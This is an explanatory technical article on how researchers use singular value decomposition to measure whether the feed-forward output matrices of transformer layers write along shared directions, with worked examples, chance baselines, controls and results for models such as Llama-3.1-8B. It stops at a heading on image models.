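# Shared output directions across layers in transformer feed-forward networks

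## What a feed-forward sublayer writes, and what a singular vector is

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, a list of d numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, which processes each token on its own. Each sublayer computes an update of d numbers and adds it to the token's vector rather than overwriting it.

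All layers add to one vector, and they may do so along the same directions or different ones. Researchers study this mainly in the weights. They find the direction in which the last matrix of each feed-forward sublayer can write most strongly, then compare these directions across layers. If the directions agree, neighbouring layers may be building up or revising the same quantity. This is relevant to how a model stores what it has computed and whether engineers can merge or drop layers.

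### The residual stream and the feed-forward update

The standard name for the running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A sublayer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" by adding the product of another matrix back in. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. For a feed-forward sublayer the step is

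h ← h + W_down · a(h)

Here h is the stream, a(h) is a longer vector of m hidden activations, and W_down is the output matrix, with d rows and m columns. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) closely examines Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model in which d is 4,096 and m is 14,336.

Designs differ in how they compute the activations. The plain form, which GPT-2 uses, has one matrix before the nonlinearity:

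a(h) = GELU(W_up · Norm(h))

Norm rescales the stream. GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), with Φ the cumulative distribution of the standard normal, lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to zero. A gated sublayer multiplies two projections of the same input. In the SwiGLU version,

a(h) = SiLU(W_gate · Norm(h)) ⊙ (W_up · Norm(h))

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and SiLU(x) = x·sigmoid(x) is a curve much like GELU. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed SwiGLU along with several relatives. The third matrix costs parameters, so Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 units to 2,048, and still got a better model: a held-out log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.679 for GELU. Shazeer offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". SwiGLU has since displaced GELU in most open models, according to Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture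 Comparison*, though Google's Gemma 3 uses GeGLU, which puts GELU in the gate, as Raschka notes elsewhere.

GELU never falls below about −0.17, so a hidden unit in a plain sublayer either adds its output vector to the stream or adds almost nothing. In a gated sublayer, the unit can also subtract that vector, because W_up · Norm(h) can take either sign and make the unit's activation strongly negative.

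### Where normalisation sits

Norm in these formulas is LayerNorm or its simpler relative RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, distinguishes three places for it: the sublayer's input, its output, or the stream after the addition. Apart from this choice and the choice of nonlinearity, Everett observes, the feed-forward block has hardly changed in nearly a decade. With F standing for the sublayer, the common arrangements are these:

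| Placement | Update | Models |
|---|---|---|
| After the addition (Post-Norm) | h ← Norm(h + F(h)) | the original transformer of 2017 |
| Input only (Pre-Norm) | h ← h + F(Norm(h)) | Llama 3 and most current models |
| Output only | h ← h + Norm(F(h)) | OLMo 2, as Raschka describes it |
| Input and output (Peri-LN) | h ← h + Norm(F(Norm(h))) | Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 |

*Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which coined the name in the last row, also puts OLMo 2 in that row, as does *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025). Under either classification, OLMo 2 normalises the output, which is what matters here.

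Under Pre-Norm, W_down · a(h) is added to the residual stream with its length and direction unchanged. In trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues found that the variance of the stream grew exponentially with depth under Pre-Norm and roughly linearly under Peri-LN. Output normalisation gives the update a nearly fixed length whatever the scale of W_down. Its learned gains also stretch some coordinates and shrink others, so the update's direction can differ from that of W_down's output. Anyone who reads output directions from the weights of a Gemma or OLMo 2 model has to account for those gains.

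### The output matrix as a bank of writers

Multiplying a matrix by a vector gives a weighted sum of the matrix's columns. The update is therefore

W_down · a(h) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

where wᵢ is column i. Each hidden unit owns one column, its writer: a fixed direction in the stream, of which the sublayer adds more or less depending on the unit's activation aᵢ for the current token. The unit also has a reader, the direction in the stream that makes it respond. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, describe the sublayer in these terms, as a bank of features with one reader and one writer apiece.

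This description draws heavily on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). They called the readers keys and the writers values, and treated the sublayer as a memory in which an input that matches a key retrieves its value. They studied a 16-layer language model with 4,096 hidden units per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, annotators found at least one recognisable pattern in the texts that triggered it, such as ending in a time range. The team then turned each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top token matched the next word of the text that most strongly triggered the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing.

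Researchers still use this interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the output as the same weighted sum. The sparse autoencoders in its title are networks that researchers train separately to split activations into interpretable directions.

Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's units. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's whole output was not the top token of any single unit's value vector. Because the output is the sum of contributions from hundreds of units, a description of the output matrix has to cover them jointly.

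### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition, or SVD, gives such a description. It splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u's are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space (the left singular vectors), the v's are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space (the right singular vectors), and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 give the strength of each piece. Each piece takes the component of the input along its v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs its u scaled by the result.

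Take a toy sublayer with a two-dimensional stream and two hidden units, whose writers are (3, 4) and (0, 5). Its output matrix W has these as columns, so its rows are (3, 0) and (4, 5). Both writers have length 5, and they point 37 degrees apart. To find the decomposition, multiply W by its transpose. The product W·Wᵀ has rows (9, 12) and (12, 41), and its eigenvalues are 45 and 5. Their square roots are the singular values, σ₁ ≈ 6.71 and σ₂ ≈ 2.24. Its eigenvectors are the output directions:

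u₁ = (1, 3)/√10 ≈ (0.32, 0.95)

u₂ = (3, −1)/√10 ≈ (0.95, −0.32)

The matching input directions are v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. As a check, W·v₁ = (3, 9)/√2 ≈ (2.12, 6.36), which is 6.71 times u₁.

The direction u₁ lies exactly midway between the two writers. The output points along u₁ when both units activate equally, and no activation vector of length 1 yields an output longer than 6.71. If a token produces the activations (2, 1), the sublayer adds (6, 13), which has components of 14.2 along u₁ and 1.6 along u₂. Activations of (1, −1) give (3, −1), which lies wholly along u₂. A gated sublayer can produce these activations, but a GELU sublayer cannot.

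For a real output matrix, u₁ is the dominant output direction, the direction in the stream along which the sublayer has the highest gain. The vector v₁ is the pattern of hidden activations that produces output in that direction, and σ₁ is the size of the gain. How much the model uses this gain depends on how often real text produces something like v₁, which can't be determined from the weights alone. In the toy case, u₁ holds 90% of the total squared strength (45 out of 50), but Llama-3.1-8B's output matrices have 4,096 singular values each, and the first could be only slightly larger than the second.

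The sign of u₁ is also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both u₁ and v₁ leaves the matrix unchanged. u₁ is therefore better thought of as an axis with no preferred direction. If two layers have the same u₁, their outputs along it may reinforce each other on one token and cancel on the next.

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) applies SVD to the matrices of attention heads and feed-forward sublayers, and treats each singular direction as a candidate for a separate function. This is a reasonable working hypothesis, but SVD produces perpendicular singular vectors for any matrix. The directions a model writes in need not be perpendicular, as the toy example shows, and a direction that represents a concept could fall between two singular vectors.

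### Why directions in different layers are comparable

The left singular vectors of every output matrix lie in the residual stream, which all layers share. The residual addition preserves the coordinate system, so coordinate 17 after layer 3 is still coordinate 17 after layer 20, and the angle between two layers' dominant output directions is a meaningful comparison. The right singular vectors can't be compared this way because they describe patterns over one layer's hidden units, and units with the same index in different layers don't correspond to each other.

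The numbering of hidden units within a layer is also arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their readers and writers, does not change the function the sublayer computes, so it should not change a sound measure either. The left singular vectors stay the same because they are the eigenvectors of W·Wᵀ. This matrix is the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ over all the hidden units, so it does not depend on their order. For example, swapping the two columns of the toy matrix still gives a W·Wᵀ with rows (9, 12) and (12, 41).

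This robustness is also a limitation, as Oh and colleagues point out for any quantity that depends only on the writers. Pairing every writer with a different reader would change what the sublayer computes without changing u₁, so we can't infer from the dominant output direction when the sublayer writes along it.

Comparing output directions across layers also depends on the layers sharing the same axes. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so if you rotate the stream and every matrix that touches it to match, the model behaves as it did before. Rotating the whole stream doesn't affect the comparison, because it turns all the output directions together and preserves the angles between them. Two separately trained models have no common frame of this kind, so the comparison works only within a model. Even there, it would be a problem if the stream could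 be rotated differently at different depths.

Jeong and colleagues explain that a purely linear residual network does have this freedom. Each layer multiplies the stream by I + W, where I is the identity. One can change the frame after one layer and undo the change in the next, because the weights W can absorb the difference. A nonlinear branch cannot absorb it, so the skip path would have to change the frame, but the skip path only copies the stream. The only change of frame still possible is a single one for the entire stack, which is harmless.

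Some models of 2026 no longer keep a single residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) widens it into several parallel copies. Each sublayer reads a weighted combination of the copies and writes its output back to each with a separate weight, and a learned matrix mixes the copies between layers. Each weight is a single number applied to a whole copy, so the mixing does not change directions within a copy, and output directions stay comparable. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model with four branches, which it reads through a gate that scales each coordinate separately. This scaling can change a direction before it enters a sublayer. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) replaces the plain sum of earlier outputs with a learned weighted mixture.

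Mixture-of-experts models pose a more practical difficulty because they replace a layer's single feed-forward block with many blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in a layer, by Raschka's count. Such a layer has many output matrices and no single dominant output direction.

### What "shared" can mean

In the strictest sense, layers share an output direction if u₁ lies along the same axis in all of them, so the absolute cosine between the u₁ vectors of any two layers is close to 1.

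A looser possibility is that the direction turns slowly with depth. If u₁ turned by 10 degrees per layer, always in the same plane, every adjacent pair would have a cosine of 0.98, but the directions nine layers apart would be at right angles. Jeong and colleagues make this type of claim when they describe "smooth trajectories" across depth in released models. The average cosine over adjacent pairs is high for both a fixed direction and a slowly turning one, so distinguishing them requires comparing distant layers.

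Layers can also share a subspace, the set of all combinations of several directions, even when their dominant directions differ. Suppose layer 10 writes most strongly along p and next most strongly along a perpendicular direction q, while layer 11 has the same two in the opposite order. The cosine between their dominant output directions is zero, although the top two directions of each layer span the same plane. When σ₁ and σ₂ are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can reverse the order. Compression methods that store one set of basis vectors for several layers depend on the layers sharing a subspace.

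The overlap between two layers' output subspaces depends on how many directions each subspace includes. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer's output matrix has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns and will normally span the whole residual stream, so any two layers trivially share all 4,096 dimensions. The overlap is informative only for the strongest few directions of each layer.

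## How alignment between layers is measured

A layer's dominant output direction, u₁, is an axis in the residual stream, and the simplest way to compare two layers is to take the cosine of the angle between their axes. Output alignment is the average of this over neighbouring layers. In a model with L layers it is

1/(L − 1) · Σ |cos(u₁⁽ˡ⁾, u₁⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾)|

where the sum runs over the L − 1 adjacent pairs and the number in brackets is the layer. The u's have length 1, so each cosine is just a dot product. Jeong and colleagues call this quantity geometric continuity, and they also compute it for the right singular vectors of matrices that read from the stream.

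The formula uses the absolute value because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Without it, two layers with the same axis could score −1, and the average score across many such layers could be zero.

### The chance level

Absolute cosines are never negative, so even unrelated directions have an average above zero. To find it, take two independent random directions in d dimensions and turn the axes until the first direction lies along coordinate 1. The cosine is now simply the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each has a mean square of 1/d and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In high dimensions the distribution is very close to normal, and the mean absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The chance level is therefore

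√(2/(πd))

This is 0.80/64 ≈ 0.0125 for d = 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.80/16 ≈ 0.05 for d = 256, the width of the small networks that Jeong and colleagues trained.

The scatter around the chance level also depends on model size. In a 32-layer model with d = 4,096, the average over 31 random pairs has a standard deviation of 0.0017, so an alignment of 0.02 would be unlikely to arise by chance, though it would be far too small to matter. An 8-layer model with d = 256 has seven pairs and a standard deviation of 0.014, so an alignment of 0.07 would be consistent with chance.

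Searching for the best match raises the alignment expected by chance. Jeong and colleagues compared single attention heads by matching each one with the best-fitting head in the next layer. For 12 heads in 768 dimensions, they simulated this procedure and found a chance level of 0.071, compared with 0.029 for a single random pair.

The derivation also assumes that a random direction could point anywhere in the stream, but trained layers may use only part of it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that what each Llama layer adds to the stream clusters in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. For a realistic baseline, it compares what one layer added at one token with what the next layer added at a different token. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 that the formula implies. Random directions in about 940 dimensions would have the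 same spread, and their chance level would be 0.026. This correction makes no practical difference to an alignment of 0.7, but an alignment of 0.03 could be due to chance.

### More than one direction per layer

Output alignment ignores how much stronger u₁ is than the layer's other directions. Jeong and colleagues therefore also use a σ²-weighted version, which compares every singular vector with the one of the same rank in the next layer and weights each cosine by its share of the total squared strength. For the output side, the value for one pair of layers is

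Σₖ (σₖ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²) · |cos(uₖ⁽ˡ⁾, uₖ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾)|

with the singular values taken from layer l. If σ₁ dwarfs the rest, this is nearly the same as comparing the u₁ vectors alone. If all singular values are equal, it is the plain average over all ranks. The weights add up to 1, so the chance level is unchanged.

The two versions can differ greatly. In a 16-layer toy network, Jeong and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.94 for u₁, 0.05 (chance level) for u₂, and 0.21 for the weighted version. The strongest directions of neighbouring layers were almost perfectly aligned, but they held at most about a fifth of the squared strength.

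Both measures compare vectors rank by rank, so they miss the match when two layers have the same directions in opposite order, like p and q in the earlier example of layers 10 and 11. Write U for the matrix with layer 10's two vectors as columns and U′ for the same matrix in layer 11. The product UᵀU′ contains all four dot products:

| | Layer 11, u₁ = q | Layer 11, u₂ = p |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, u₁ = p | 0 | 1 |
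| Layer 10, u₂ = q | 1 | 0 |

Rank-by-rank comparison uses only the diagonal, where both entries are 0. Subspace overlap uses the whole table. For the top k directions of each layer it is

(1/k) · ‖UₖᵀU′ₖ‖²

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of all squared entries. Here that gives (1/2) · (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1, the highest possible value, because the two pairs of vectors span the same plane.

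For random directions, each of the k² cosines in the table has a mean square of 1/d, so the overlap expected by chance is (1/k) · k²/d = k/d. With d = 4,096, this is 0.0024 for the top 10 directions and 0.12 for the top 500. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) proves that k/d is exact and recommends overlap over several other measures of subspace similarity. Those that depend heavily on single angles collapse to zero in high dimensions, whereas overlap averages over all the angles. Overlap uses squared cosines, so an alignment of 0.7 corresponds to an overlap of 0.49 at k = 1.

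An intermediate overlap is ambiguous. A value of 0.5 at k = 10 could mean that the layers share five directions exactly and are otherwise orthogonal, or that ten directions in one layer each lie 45 degrees from their counterparts in the other. The singular values of UₖᵀU′ₖ, which are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, distinguish these cases.

Plotting overlap against k also helps. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) does this for separate training runs of a small network. The overlap followed k/d at every k when the runs had learned nothing in common, and rose above k/d over a long range of k when they had found the same signal. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced a memory-efficient fine-tuning method, uses a version of the overlap measure that allows the two sets of directions to differ in size. With sizes of 1 and 10, it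 gives the fraction of the squared length of one layer's u₁ that lies within the span of the next layer's top ten directions. This is a good test for a direction that is still present in the next layer but ranks lower there.

### When the top singular values are close

A layer's u₁ is well defined only if σ₁ is clearly larger than σ₂. For example, the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 5) has the first axis as its dominant output direction, u₁. Changing both zeros to 0.1, about 1% of σ₁, turns u₁ by 1.1 degrees. The same change to the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 9.9) turns u₁ by 32 degrees.

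The general result goes back to Davis and Kahan, and Wedin extended it to singular vectors. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient form. If a change of size ε (its largest singular value) turns u₁ by an angle θ, then

sin θ ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ε)ε / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

The gap is in the denominator, so the bound loosens as the gap shrinks. The formula limits the turn to about 3 degrees in the first example, but in the second the right-hand side is larger than 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. *Matrix Perturbation* (2023) notes that the gap is smaller than the noise in many applications.

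If σ₁ and σ₂ were equal, any direction in the plane of u₁ and u₂ would qualify as u₁. The cosine between two layers sharing that plane would then depend on which directions the software returned, and would average about 0.64. Layers that share the plane completely may therefore appear only moderately aligned. It is better to report the gap between σ₁ and σ₂ alongside u₁, and to use subspace overlap where the gap is small.

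A related check is whether σ₁ is larger than the singular values expected from a random matrix. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) use the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the range of singular values of a large matrix with independent random entries. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, the range is 0.47 to 1.53 times s√14,336, where s is the standard deviation of the entries. All 4,096 singular values of a random matrix fall within this range, so neighbouring values are very close together. If a trained matrix's σ₁ is also within the range, there is little reason to treat u₁ as special.

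### Output to output, or output to input

Output alignment compares what one layer writes with what the next layer writes. An older result concerns the match between what one layer writes and what the next layer reads. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, studied networks that multiply their input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinearity and no skip connections. They proved that as gradient descent trains such a network to separate two linearly separable classes, each matrix comes to be dominated by its first piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and

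|cos(u₁⁽ˡ⁾, v₁⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾)| → 1

Each layer ends up writing along the direction the next layer is most sensitive to. This makes sense in a chain, where anything the next matrix does not pick up is lost.

The two quantities are independent. If every layer reads along q and writes along a perpendicular direction p, output alignment is 1 and Ji and Telgarsky's quantity is 0, because all the layers add to the same direction and none responds to it. If each layer instead reads the direction the previous layer wrote and writes along a new perpendicular direction, output alignment is 0 and Ji and Telgarsky's quantity is 1.

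Output alignment and output-to-input match also differ in trained networks. Jeong and colleagues measured both in 16-layer toy networks. In a network with skip connections, ReLU activations and LayerNorm, output alignment was 0.91 and the output-to-input match was 0.30. In a purely linear chain without skip connections, output alignment was at chance (0.055), while the match was 0.31.

In a plain chain of layers, only the output-to-input match, between u₁ of one layer and v₁ of the next, is meaningful. Rotating the coordinates between the two layers doesn't change what the network computes. It turns these two vectors together, which preserves the angle between them, but it can change the angle between the two layers' u₁ vectors. A transformer's residual stream gives all layers the same coordinates, so both comparisons are meaningful there. Computing the output-to-input match then requires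 the first right singular vector of the next layer's W_gate or W_up, and the match leaves out the attention sublayer between the two feed-forward layers.

### Why adjacent layers are not enough

For the output matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, Jeong and colleagues report an output alignment of 0.70, 56 times the chance level. As with the slowly turning direction described earlier, a value this high does not mean that the model has one main output direction across all its layers.

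Suppose the direction turns at random from layer to layer, keeping a cosine of 0.7 with its predecessor each time:

u⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = 0.7 · u⁽ˡ⁾ + 0.714 · n

where n is a fresh random unit vector perpendicular to u⁽ˡ⁾. (The coefficient 0.714 keeps the length at 1, since 0.49 + 0.51 = 1.) The fresh part has nothing to do with earlier layers, so each step multiplies the expected cosine with any earlier layer by 0.7. Layers m steps apart have a cosine of 0.7ᵐ. That is 0.49 after two steps and 0.17 after five. After 12 steps it is 0.014, about the chance level for d = 4,096.

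Other arrangements give the same cosine between adjacent layers. Each layer's direction could combine one fixed axis, shared by all layers, with a random part unique to that layer. If the fixed axis accounts for 70% of the squared length, every pair of layers has a cosine of 0.7, however far apart they are. The direction could also rotate steadily within a single plane, by 45.6 degrees per layer.

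| Layers apart | Independent random turns | Fixed axis plus private part | Steady rotation in one plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 12 | chance | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 31 | chance | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Only the fixed axis is a persistent output direction in the ordinary sense. In the rotating case, the layers share a plane, and the cosine between their directions rises and falls as the direction rotates. With random turns, no alignment remains between the first and last layers.

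The average can also obscure abrupt changes in direction between adjacent layers. If 22 of the 31 adjacent pairs in a 32-layer model had a cosine of 0.98 and the other nine were at chance, the output alignment would again be 0.70. The model would then have ten groups of consecutive layers, each with its own direction.

Telling these cases apart requires the cosine for every pair of layers, which in a 32-layer model means 496 pairs instead of the 31 adjacent ones. In a heat map of these cosines, a fixed axis appears as an even colour, random turns as a band along the diagonal that fades with distance, and blocks as squares. *DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) uses such heat maps to present its own measure of weight similarity, which matches individual columns of the matrices.

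### What principal component analysis adds

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the perpendicular axes along which a set of points varies most. Jeong and colleagues apply it to the set of u₁ vectors, one per layer. They flip signs where necessary so that each vector has a positive dot product with the one before, subtract the mean, and compute how much of the variance the first three axes explain. For 32 unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions, three axes explain about 10%. For the output matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, they explained 52%, and the layers lay along a smooth curve in a three-dimensional plot.

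PCA can show that the u₁ vectors stay within a small subspace, as they would if they rotated in a plane. But a smooth curve and a high percentage of explained variance are weaker evidence of this than they look, because a random walk can produce both. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that the first component alone explains about 60% of the variance of a long random walk in a space of very many dimensions. They also proved that the walk traces smooth curves when projected onto the leading components, even though each step is independent of the one before.

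They also analyzed a walk with a pull towards the origin. When the pull gives successive points a correlation of 0.7, this walk is equivalent to the independent random turns described above. For 32 layers, its first three components explain about 43% of the variance. The 52% in Llama-3.1-8B is far above the figure for unrelated directions but only moderately above that for a direction that wanders and never returns.

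Subtracting the mean creates a second problem because it removes whatever all the layers have in common. If every layer had exactly the same u₁, there would be no variance left to explain. With the fixed axis plus private parts, centring leaves only the random private parts, so the first three components explain about 10% of the variance. The analysis would therefore show structure only in the arrangement that lacks a persistent direction.

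The length of the mean vector, which the centring step already computes, provides this missing information. For 32 layers, it would be about 0.84 with the fixed axis, 0.40 with random turns and 0.18 with unrelated directions. PCA without centring would also show the fixed axis, as the first component.

### What the weights leave out

What a layer actually writes also depends on its hidden activations, a. With W for the output matrix, the covariance of the update W·a over many tokens is

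W C Wᵀ

where C is the covariance of the activations. The variance along u₁ comes to σ₁² · v₁ᵀC v₁: the squared gain multiplied by the variance of the activations along v₁.

If a matrix has singular values 3 and 1, and the activations are uncorrelated with a variance of 1 along v₁ and 25 along v₂, the output variance is 9 · 1 = 9 along u₁ and 1 · 25 = 25 along u₂. The second direction accounts for 74% of the output variance, although its gain is a third as large. Correlation between the activations along v₁ and v₂ rotates the main direction of the output away from u₂. With a covariance of 4, it lies 28 degrees from u₂, toward u₁.

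How well v₁ matches the activations must be measured. Staats and colleagues computed C for layers of several models on ordinary text and looked for its eigenvectors among the right singular vectors of the weights. In the tenth block of Llama-3.1-8B, they found clear matches for the query, key and value matrices of the attention sublayer, but very little overlap for the output matrix of the feed-forward sublayer. In Pythia, an older model without gating, the feed-forward output matrix showed increased overlap at both ends of the spectrum. They suspect that gating makes some of the output matrix's weights redundant in Llama. Their result means that the dominant output direction in Llama's weights is not a reliable guide to the main direction of the actual output.

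A covariance also leaves out the mean. If a layer's activations have a non-zero average ā, the layer adds the constant vector W·ā to the residual stream at every token. This vector may well lie along u₁, but it carries no information about the text because it is the same for every token.

### Controls

The first control is a set of random matrices with the same singular values as the trained ones. Freshly initialised matrices are a poor comparison because training changes the singular values as well as the directions. Jeong and colleagues multiplied each weight matrix of a trained toy network by random rotations on both sides, which left the singular values unchanged to within 0.01% but reduced the alignment of the v₁ vectors from 0.96 to 0.05. For plain output alignment, this control only reproduces the chance level given by the formula √(2/(πd)), whatever the singular values. It matters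 when researchers select best matches, drop coordinates or apply gains, because any of these can shift the chance level. The random matrices must then go through the same steps as the trained ones.

A study should also check how much of the alignment comes from a handful of coordinates, since some coordinates of the residual stream take far larger values than the rest. If each layer's u₁ has an entry of 0.8 in coordinate 17 and random entries elsewhere, any two layers have a cosine of about 0.64, all of it from that one coordinate. To test for this, a study can delete the few largest rows from every output matrix, recompute the singular vectors and measure the alignment again. The vectors need to be recomputed, not just zeroed in those coordinates, because a different direction may dominate once the rows are gone. If the alignment disappears, it was real but consisted of every layer writing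 to the same few coordinates.

In GPT-2 the update is W·a + b, where the bias b adds the same vector to every token. The singular value decomposition of W does not include b, so output alignment would miss a large constant direction that layers share through their biases. The cosines between the biases, or better, between the mean updates W·ā + b, should be reported alongside those between the u₁ vectors.

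In a model that normalises the sublayer's output, the matrix to decompose is W with each row multiplied by the learned gain for that coordinate. The toy output matrix from the previous section, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), has u₁ ≈ (0.32, 0.95). If the gains are 3 and 1, the rows become (9, 0) and (4, 5), and u₁ turns by 41 degrees to about (0.86, 0.51). A low alignment in the raw weights of a Gemma or OLMo 2 model is therefore weak evidence that its layers write in different directions. Gains that are larger for the same coordinates in every layer would produce some alignment even between random matrices, so the random controls need the gains too. For output-to-input comparisons, W_gate and W_up should include the gains of the next layer's input normalisation.

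Even with these controls, absolute values are hard to compare between studies. Jeong and colleagues found that v₁ alignment in toy networks with skip connections but no activation function ranged from 0.04 to 0.64, depending on width and training schedule. The ranking of architectures was stable across these changes, so they advise comparing these values only between conditions within one setup.

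## What the weights of released models show

Jeong and colleagues decomposed the weights of six language models and two image models to see how common output alignment is. Their code for Llama-3.1-8B is public and runs on an ordinary processor, so readers can check the figures for that model.

### Llama-3.1-8B, matrix by matrix

Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has seven weight matrices, three in the feed-forward sublayer (W_gate, W_up and W_down) and four in attention. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a token attends to, the value matrix extracts information from those tokens, and the attention output matrix writes the result into the residual stream.

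Jeong and colleagues measured the alignment of input directions (v₁) for the matrices that read from the residual stream and of output directions (u₁) for the two that write to it. The last column gives the share of the variation across layers that three principal components explain.

| Matrix | Side facing the stream | Average over 31 adjacent pairs | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | output | 0.89 | 76% |
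| Query | input | 0.82 | 55% |
| W_gate | input | 0.80 | 53% |
| Key | input | 0.77 | 51% |
| W_down | output | 0.70 | 52% |
| W_up | input | 0.61 | 42% |
| Value | input | 0.13 | 19% |
| Random directions | | 0.0125 | about 10% |

Neighbouring feed-forward sublayers write most strongly in similar directions, though attention sublayers do so more consistently. The value matrix is the exception, as its input directions are only weakly aligned and its output directions are aligned only at chance level (0.02). But when Jeong and colleagues multiplied the value matrix by the attention output matrix, the product's output directions had an alignment of 0.80.

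Most matrices show no alignment across layers on the side that does not connect to the residual stream. Three components explain only about 11% of the variation in W_down's input directions. This is expected because these directions are patterns over hidden units, whose numbering is arbitrary in each layer.

W_gate is an exception. Its output directions are also patterns over hidden units, yet their alignment is 0.57, probably because nearly all the entries in each direction have the same sign. Any two such vectors have a high cosine, whatever the order of their entries. The cosine would be about 0.64 if the entries' sizes followed a half-normal distribution. If so, moving the stream along one direction would open or close most of a layer's gates together.

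The attention output directions move along a nearly straight path from the first layer to the last, and a single component explains 56% of their variation. If the direction turned at random from layer to layer, with the same adjacent cosine of 0.89, one component would explain about 36% and three about 67%, so the actual drift is steadier than random turning. The case for steady drift is weaker for W_down, where one component explains 52% of the variation, only moderately more than random turns would produce.

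Neither result establishes a persistent direction, because Jeong and colleagues give cosines only for adjacent layers.

### Five more language models

Jeong and colleagues repeated the analysis on five language models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For these models, they report the shares explained by principal components rather than the cosines between adjacent layers. The last column of the table below gives the share that three components would explain if the layers' directions were unrelated, which depends mainly on the number of layers.

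| Model | Layers | Feed-forward type | Three components, output side of W_down | Unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | SwiGLU | 52% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | SwiGLU | 48% | 10% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 64 | SwiGLU | 55% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | SwiGLU | 31% | 4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | GELU | between 31% and 81% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | GeGLU | at most 19% | 8% |

The range for GPT-2 XL covers the attention and feed-forward output matrices in all four additional models that follow Llama-3.1-8B's pattern. Those four come from OpenAI, Alibaba, LG and Meta, so the pattern is not limited to one developer. It also appears with and without gating.

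The low share for Llama-3.1-70B could result from its greater number of layers, even if its adjacent layers are as aligned as those of the 8B model. A direction that changes a little at each layer changes more in total over more layers, so three components capture less of its variation. If the direction turned randomly at each layer, with a cosine of 0.8 between adjacent layers, the share over 80 layers would be about 31%.

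Google's Gemma-3-12B is the exception. Its matrices that read from the residual stream resemble those of the other models, but the shares for its two output matrices are only 13% and 19%. Jeong and colleagues conclude that these two matrices have little structure on the output side.

The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. A share of 19% is still more than twice the level for unrelated directions, and over 48 layers, a direction that turned randomly at each layer, with a cosine of 0.5 between adjacent layers, would produce about the same share. Gemma's layers could even share a fixed axis, which PCA with centring would miss.

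The raw weights also leave out the learned gains that Gemma 3 applies to each sublayer's output. These gains could change the dominant output direction substantially, but Jeong and colleagues do not discuss them.

### Two image models

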